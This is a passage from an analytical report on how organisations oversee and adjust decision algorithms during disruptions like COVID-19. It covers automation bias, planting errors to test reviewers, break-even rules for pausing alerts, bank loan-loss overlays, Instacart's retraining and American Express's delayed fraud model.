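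Later work in cardiology is more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of a model's responses contained clinically significant inventions, such as a scan finding that nobody had stated. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually spotted these, and together they made fewer errors overall. But the trial did not directly test the model alone, so it does not show whether the cardiologists removed more errors than they added.

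### Green's case against required oversight

If reviewers are this unreliable, a rule requiring them could do harm. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes this argument about governments in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. He uses "human oversight" to mean case review.

Green first claims that most people cannot do what these policies require. London police officers thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

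Green argues that ineffective oversight is harmful because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt. In a 2016 case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Green points out that a score has a purpose only if it changes some decisions, so it needs to be good enough to justify that influence.

Requiring people to oversee a system also gives managers someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had made a mistake, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to give them that system.

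Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify the algorithm in writing and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The agency would test this oversight on laypeople first, then on practitioners, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the result. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

His reading of the evidence is somewhat too bleak. He mentions the child-welfare hotline, where workers often recognised wrong scores, but gives it little weight. Experts doing their own jobs also seem less prone to automation bias than the typical experimental subject. But his proposal does not depend on that reading, because an agency has even more reason to test its own oversight if oversight sometimes works and sometimes fails.

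An experiment before adoption shows only how well staff catch the algorithm's ordinary errors. In a disruption, both the errors and the staff may be different, so the agency would need to repeat at least a small test in the new conditions.

Green's critics reply that people can design oversight well and measure whether it works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to act on it, and intentions that suit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a seminar of researchers from several fields, adds that effective oversight must reduce the risks that human intervention creates. In the example, human intervention added 98 errors. Both works are frameworks that an organisation can use to decide what to test, but they don't show that its oversight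 will pass those tests.

Green is also right that even effective oversight has a limit, because a perfect reviewer would make an unjust surveillance system more accurate and therefore harder to oppose. The EDPS makes a related point in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which says that an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. An existing algorithm may have met that standard at launch but fail it in the second week of a lockdown.

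### Independent information and a first opinion

An organisation helps reviewers most by giving them facts the algorithm did not have, such as a cardholder's answer on the phone. An explanation of the algorithm's reasoning is a poor substitute. The EDPS paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for written cases. Their choices became less accurate when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

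A reviewer can also record a judgement before seeing the algorithm's output. Green considers this one of the more promising remedies for automation bias, and the EDPS suggests it for non-urgent tasks. It takes longer, so a hospital might require it for one case in ten.

Once the outcomes are known, the hospital can also use these cases to compare the algorithm, the unaided reviewer and the final decision on the same patients. Organisations lacked this comparison in 2020.

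Reviewers need enough time to use the information. A manager could time a few careful reviews and use the results to limit how many cases each reviewer handles. If opening the record and checking two facts takes three minutes, a reviewer can handle about 140 cases in seven hours, and the software could query any approval made in under a minute. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during it. When a disruption brings more cases than reviewers can handle within this limit, the organisation should send a smaller share of them to review instead of cutting the time for each.

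Requiring a minimum review time cannot ensure that reviewers think carefully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes mixed findings from earlier research on whether time pressure increases automation bias. Timing data is better used to look for changes in how people review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which may mean that reviewers are paying less attention.

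### Planting errors to test reviewers

The approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. In the example with 2% errors, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of outputs, the actual reviewers approve 97.8%, and someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. The EDPS paper mentions an audit of a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That may be too often, but nobody can tell without knowing how often the system was right.

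Planting errors is a direct way to measure how often reviewers catch them. Airport security already does this with software that adds a fictional weapon to an X-ray image at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they found it. This also makes targets less rare, which should help screeners stay alert.

A benefits agency could plant 50 false refusals among a month's 10,000 cases. If reviewers catch 30, their estimated catch rate is 60%, and the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. This estimate is precise enough to reveal a team that approves everything, but if ten reviewers share the 50 cases, five each is far too few to estimate any one reviewer's catch rate reliably. A senior caseworker can re-examine the outputs that reviewers reversed to measure how many reversals were wrong.

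Planted errors must never reach a real claimant, and the EDPS checklist permits them only when they harm neither the people affected nor the reviewers' work. They should also resemble the errors that the disruption produces. A hospital whose patients have stopped coming in for tests should plant a made-up case of a very ill patient with an empty record and a score that indicates low risk. If it reuses last year's planted cases, its reviewers may do well on them and still miss the new errors.

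### Authority, rotation and practice

Reviewers also have to be willing to act on the errors they find. Advisers at Polish job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. According to the EDPS paper, some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so, and the advisers had too many cases and too little guidance. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many processed them without a proper review.

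Even without explicit targets, staff may favour their employer. The EDPS cites field experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests first. An organisation that wants reviewers to protect customers has to tell them so and judge their work on whether they do.

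The EDPS checklist calls for a formal right to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. Overriding a single output should also take no more effort than approving it. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's sign-off for each override, which may prevent bad reversals in ordinary times but will also discourage good ones. During a disruption, agencies should suspend the sign-off, as the table of two reviewers suggests, and ask for a short reason for a sample of approvals as well as for overrides.

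Mackworth's result suggests moving people off continuous monitoring after about half an hour. They could alternate between monitoring and calling customers or examining full records. Rotation needs more trained people than a fixed team does.

Staff should also practise without the algorithm, and the EDPS checklist recommends testing them this way periodically. One safe method is to have a radiologist rank a morning's scans by urgency unaided while the algorithm runs in the background, then compare the two lists before any patient has waited too long. If she consistently misses urgent scans that the algorithm finds, she needs more practice before the hospital can rely on her as its fallback. The exercise also shows how many scans an hour the department can handle without the algorithm.

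## Acting on what a check finds

When a check finds a fault, the organisation has options besides leaving the algorithm on or switching it off. The table orders eight responses by how much of the algorithm's work each one changes. The times are approximate because organisations approve changes at different speeds.

| Response | Time to start | What it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
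| Keep running and watch | None | Up-to-date monitoring figures | Nobody has fixed the value at which watching must end |
| Change the alert threshold | Hours | Recent scores and the cost of each kind of error | Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed cases |
| Exclude the affected cases | Hours to days | A recorded detail that identifies them | Nobody checks the excluded cases |
| Require case review | Days | Reviewers with information the algorithm lacks | The queue outgrows the staff |
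| Apply an overlay | Days to weeks | An expert estimate of the size and direction of the error | It stays after the reason for it has gone |
| Retrain on recent data | Days to months | Enough labelled cases from after the change | Conditions change again |
| Redesign | Months | New inputs as well as new labels | It arrives after the disruption |
| Pause and use the fallback | Minutes | Evidence that the fallback would do better | Staff are out of practice or too few |

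Pausing an algorithm is the most far-reaching response but also one of the fastest, so an organisation can pause it or exclude some cases on the first day while engineers work on a slower repair.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the problem. In the supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues recommend recalibration when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining or redesign when doctors or patients start to behave differently. For unexpected events such as a new disease, they say only that the remedy depends on what went wrong. A higher alert threshold can help if the algorithm still ranks cases well, as the VA's did in 2020, but it does little if thieves have moved to purchases that a fraud-detection algorithm scores as safe.

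### Excluding cases from the fraud detector

Excluding the affected cases can look better than it is. In the example where the lockdown changed only the mix of payments, the bank's fraud detector raised 410 alerts a day, of which 160 were real frauds, and investigators could clear 260. Of the 410 alerts, 284 concerned shops that were new to the customer, and only 64 of those (23%) were frauds. Excluding them would leave 126 alerts, of which 96 (76%) were frauds, but it would also drop the other 64 frauds.

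| What investigators check | Frauds they find a day |
|---|---|
| 260 alerts in random order | About 101 |
| Only the 126 alerts about familiar shops | 96 |
| Those 126, then 134 of the alerts about new shops | About 126 |

If the bank stopped the detector from flagging payments to new shops, the share of alerts that are fraud would rise from 39% to 76%, but investigators would find slightly fewer frauds than with no change. They would find the most fraud by keeping all the alerts and checking payments to familiar shops first.

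### When a pause pays

Whoever has the power to pause an algorithm needs a figure at which to use it. Suppose a hospital's algorithm raises 100 alerts a day. A true alert is worth 10 units because staff can help the patient sooner, and a false one costs 1 unit of staff time. With p as the positive predictive value:

daily gain = alerts × (10 × p − (1 − p))

The net gain is zero when 10p = 1 − p, so p = 1/11, or about 9%. If 15% of the alerts are true, the hospital gains 150 units and loses 85, a net gain of 65 a day. If 5% are true, it gains 50 and loses 95, a net loss of 45.

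In this calculation, the fallback is worth nothing. Suppose instead that when the algorithm is off, nurses make an extra round of the wards, worth a net 30 units a day. The algorithm must then beat 30 units, so the break-even point rises to about 12%. At 10%, the algorithm still brings a gain of 10 units a day, but the hospital would do better to pause it. If there is no extra round, and switching over would lose a short-staffed ward 20 units a day through confusion and delay, the break-even point falls to about 7%.

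The value of a true alert also depends on what staff would have noticed without it. If nurses are already treating half of the patients whom the algorithm correctly flags, the average true alert is worth 5 units. About 17% of alerts must then be true for the algorithm to break even, and an algorithm with 15% true alerts loses 10 units a day. A hospital that counts every true alert at full value may therefore keep an algorithm running too long.

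Before pausing the alerts, the hospital should check whether the loss comes mainly from those with lower scores. Suppose 4 of the day's 5 true alerts are among the 30 with the highest scores. Those 30 produce a net gain of 14 units, while the other 70 produce a net loss of 59. Raising the threshold so that staff receive only the top 30 would turn the overall loss of 45 units into a gain of 14, though the nurses' extra round would still be worth more.

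One day's count also leaves the real rate uncertain. If 5 of 100 alerts are true, the real rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, so it might be above the 9% break-even point. After a second day with the same result, the range is about 2% to 9%. If the first estimate was right, waiting for the second day means a loss of 45 units. That loss may be acceptable here, but it would not be if each false alert sent a patient for a risky procedure.

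### Bank overlays in 2020 and 2021

An overlay is a documented human adjustment to a model's outputs as a group. During the pandemic, banks made large overlays to the outputs of models that predict loan losses. Under IFRS 9, an accounting standard that took effect in 2018, banks set aside money (provisions) for expected loan losses without waiting for borrowers to default. Their models estimate these losses partly from economic forecasts and partly from borrowers' recent records.

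Government support made both kinds of input misleading. In the spring of 2020, the economic outlook was terrible, so the models predicted heavy losses, although support schemes would keep many borrowers solvent. A year later, the outlook had improved and few borrowers were behind on their payments, partly because of the same support and partly because borrowers on payment holidays had no payments due. The models then predicted implausibly small losses.

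Saporta (2021), then head of prudential policy at the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, reported the size of the adjustments in *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting*. For every £100 of losses that the models predicted, major British banks expected about £91 after overlays in June 2020 and about £121 in June 2021. In 2020, individual banks' overlays ranged from a cut of more than 30% to an increase of 73%. In 2021, every bank in the review adjusted upwards, by 7% to 78%.

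So the average adjustment changed direction within a year. A bank that left a downward overlay from 2020 in place would have been lowering a figure that was already too low.

Saporta reports that banks brought in more senior staff to challenge the models' outputs, but does not say who gave final approval. Some banks postponed independent reviews of their models to concentrate on calculating overlays, and they often based the overlays on data and calculations outside their normal controls. In draft principles, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2022) says that exceptions to a bank's normal rules for using models should be temporary and have senior management's support.

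In September 2020, the Bank of England told banks that, even before the pandemic, some significant models had failed validation or needed improvement, and banks were relying on adjustments.

### What supervisors criticised

Supervisors worried that banks would remove overlays too early or too late. In 2021, Saporta called overlays "only a temporary solution", but also complained that banks had made little progress on rules to stop staff removing them before dealing with the underlying problem. Few banks had investigated whether a model's error came from temporary data or from a lasting weakness. A bank that doesn't know this has no good way to decide when to end an overlay.

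By June 2022, most banks had removed most of their COVID-19 overlays, as Saporta (2022), in *Thematic feedback from the 2021/2022 round of written auditor reporting*, reported. But overlays still made up about 17% of provisions, compared with 22% a year earlier, because banks had added new ones for inflation and supply problems. (These are shares of the final provisions, so they are not comparable with the 21% increase above.)

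Saporta (2023), in *Thematic feedback from the 2022/2023 round of written auditor reporting*, made the criticism more specific by objecting to crude overlays, such as lowering the credit score of every company in an industry by one notch. Some banks had removed overlays after building a better model, as she wanted. Others still used old models that they themselves rated as underperforming.

The European Central Bank (ECB) was more favourable to overlays. Its *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) found that overlays made up roughly a quarter of provisions on loans that borrowers were still repaying, with no sign of a decline. The ECB thought this reasonable because new risks keep appearing and banks lack the data to model them. It considered a well-founded overlay better than a statistical model with too little data, and thought either was better than ignoring the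 risk.

However, the ECB also found that banks' overlays were correlated with their profits before provisions, while the models' own figures were not. It took this as a sign that some banks were using overlays to manage the profits they reported. Riskier loans could also explain the correlation, because they tend to earn more and need larger provisions, but then the models' figures should probably have shown the same pattern. The finding is a good reason to have overlays approved by someone whose bonus does not depend on profits.

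The PRA's position had changed little by the autumn of 2025. In *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, Bailey (2025) asked banks to check that their overlays cover all the risks their models miss, and to rebuild models so that they need fewer large overlays. He also wanted banks to set operating boundaries, the range of conditions in which they expect a model to work. For example, a bank might not trust a model once inflation rises above any level in its training data. In 2021, Saporta had found only one bank that checked which models had probably passed their "breaking point". Four years later, some banks still had no such process and no plan to introduce one.

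Operating boundaries would be useful outside banking too, because they can trigger a review before any outcomes are known. A hospital could record the ranges of patient numbers and emergency case shares in an algorithm's training data, and start a review when either figure leaves its range.

### Instacart shortens its data window

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether its shoppers will find each item in a particular store. From mid-March 2020, customers emptied the shelves of toilet paper and other goods. A measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020).

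Engineers had been training the model on several weeks of shoppers' reports that an item was "found" or "not found", and they reduced this to at most ten days. Suppose the old window was 28 days. Five days after panic buying began, only 18% of the data in that window would have come from the new conditions, compared with half in a ten-day window. But a shorter window contains fewer examples. An item that shoppers look for once a day would have 10 reports instead of 28, which would make the random error in its estimated availability about two-thirds larger.

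Instacart also began updating its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. By June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%. It is unclear how much the engineers' changes contributed, because stores were also restocking their shelves.

Instacart later explained that its model needs many observations before it adapts, and that changing thresholds is faster. Customers can order an item only if its predicted chance of being in stock meets the threshold. The company can set a separate threshold for each retailer, location and type of product, so it can be stricter about toilet paper in one city without hiding bread in another.

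A strict threshold can keep Instacart from learning that an item is back in stock, because shoppers do not look for items that customers cannot order. Instacart could avoid this by continuing to offer a few items that may be out of stock, much as Greece reserved some of its border tests for travellers whose risk was uncertain.

### American Express delays a new model

American Express had a harder choice because its delayed fraud detector, mentioned earlier, was about to replace an existing one. The team had planned to finish introducing the new model, Gen X, by March 2020, when the lockdowns began. Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021) describes how the company kept its existing model running while it overhauled Gen X.

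Staff monitored the old model around the clock and introduced what the article calls manual overrides for types of payment the model was likely to flag as suspicious. Each override covered a whole type of payment, so the overrides were closer to overlays or exclusions than to decisions on individual cases. They let the company respond quickly, but thieves could have exploited any type of payment it had decided to trust. The company gave no figures on how many frauds this let through.

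The overhaul was slow partly because people everywhere had moved online, which increased demand for cloud computing. Staff said capacity was so short that testing a single idea took up to a month, and engineers worked at weekends, when there was less competition for servers. Amazon, which supplied the capacity, declined to give usage figures. A disruption can therefore slow retraining just when it makes retraining necessary. An organisation that relies on retraining should find out whether its supplier guarantees capacity.

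In mid-November 2020, the company switched on the new model for 10% of cardholders and watched closely for complaints. It extended the model to all 112 million cards in January 2021. The process should have taken about three months. Tech Brew also casts doubt on New America's claim that the delayed model performed 30% better than older ones. It attributes that improvement to the company's first machine-learning fraud model, introduced in 2014.

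### Will the new conditions last?

Retraining is worthwhile only if the new conditions last long enough, so Hollister had doubts about retraining retailers' stock models. But she thought it was worth training software to recognise COVID-19 misinformation, because the false claims would probably change slowly, did serious harm and supplied plenty of data.

Suppose a retailer needs 20 days and $60,000 to retrain a stock model, and the new version then saves $1,500 a day. The new version needs 40 days of use to repay its cost, so the conditions it was retrained for must last at least 60 days from the start of the work. If the retailer expects a lockdown to end within a month, it should have staff adjust the orders by hand instead.

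Instacart's experience suggests that this caution applies more to redesign and expensive one-off retraining than to routine updates. Conditions changed again in early June, when protests affected shopping and store opening hours, but Instacart already had a steady supply of shoppers' reports and could keep retraining. An organisation that gets labels quickly and has automated its retraining has less reason to wait for a "new normal".

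A model can also fit temporary conditions too closely. Saporta warned in 2021 that if banks added pandemic data to their loan models too mechanically, the models might predict too few defaults once government support ended. To avoid this, some banks put off updating their models, which left them with a backlog of models built on data several years old. In 2022, she asked for a clear framework for deciding when to include data from a crisis, and for risk committees to monitor the combined effect of those decisions. The combined effect matters because one mistaken choice about 2020 data could affect every model in the bank.

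### Returning to normal

An organisation should set an expiry date for each emergency measure when it introduces it, because otherwise the measure will continue until someone finds time to end it. On that date, the organisation should decide whether to keep the measure, rather than let it end automatically. If a bank's upward overlay from June 2021 had lapsed on a fixed date, its provisions could have fallen back to the model's implausibly low figure.

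The organisation also needs exit criteria, which state what must be true before a measure ends. For three of the measures discussed here, they might look like this:

| Measure | Exit criterion | Decision due |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigators check familiar shops first | Investigators could clear every alert for two weeks running | After 30 days |
| Overlay on loan losses | The bank knows why the model was wrong, and either the cause has gone or a new model allows for it | Every three months |
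| Paused hospital alerts | The algorithm beats the fallback in a test on new cases | After 14 days |

Before restarting the paused alerts, the hospital can run the algorithm silently, scoring patients without showing staff the results. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this when a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, and it suits a restart just as well. The test should include only patients who arrived after conditions changed and whose records engineers did not use for retraining.

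Suppose the silent algorithm raises 700 alerts in a week, and 105 of them (15%) are true. The real rate is probably between 12.5% and 18%, just above the break-even point of about 12% set by the nurses' extra round. A single day with 15 true alerts out of 100 would not be enough to show this, because the real rate could be as low as 9%. If the algorithm passes, the hospital could restart it on a few wards first, as American Express did with a tenth of its cardholders, and keep the extra round elsewhere until it has results from those wards.

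If engineers retrained the model for the disruption, the organisation should also test the old version on new data, because it may again perform better, and should keep the disruption version. Finlayson and colleagues mention using different models at different times of year to deal with flu seasons. A hospital could similarly keep a lockdown model in reserve, provided it tests that model again before using it.

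Finally, someone has to record what happened for the next reviewers, including the figures staff had when they made each decision, who made it, which options they rejected and what result they expected. Without the expected result, reviewers cannot tell whether a measure worked or conditions improved on their own.

The record should also give the exact dates of every emergency measure, because these measures affect the data engineers will later use for training. If the bank stopped flagging power tool orders for six weeks, investigators would not have phoned those customers, and the bank would have confirmed fewer of the frauds. Engineers who did not know this might conclude that such orders had been unusually safe.
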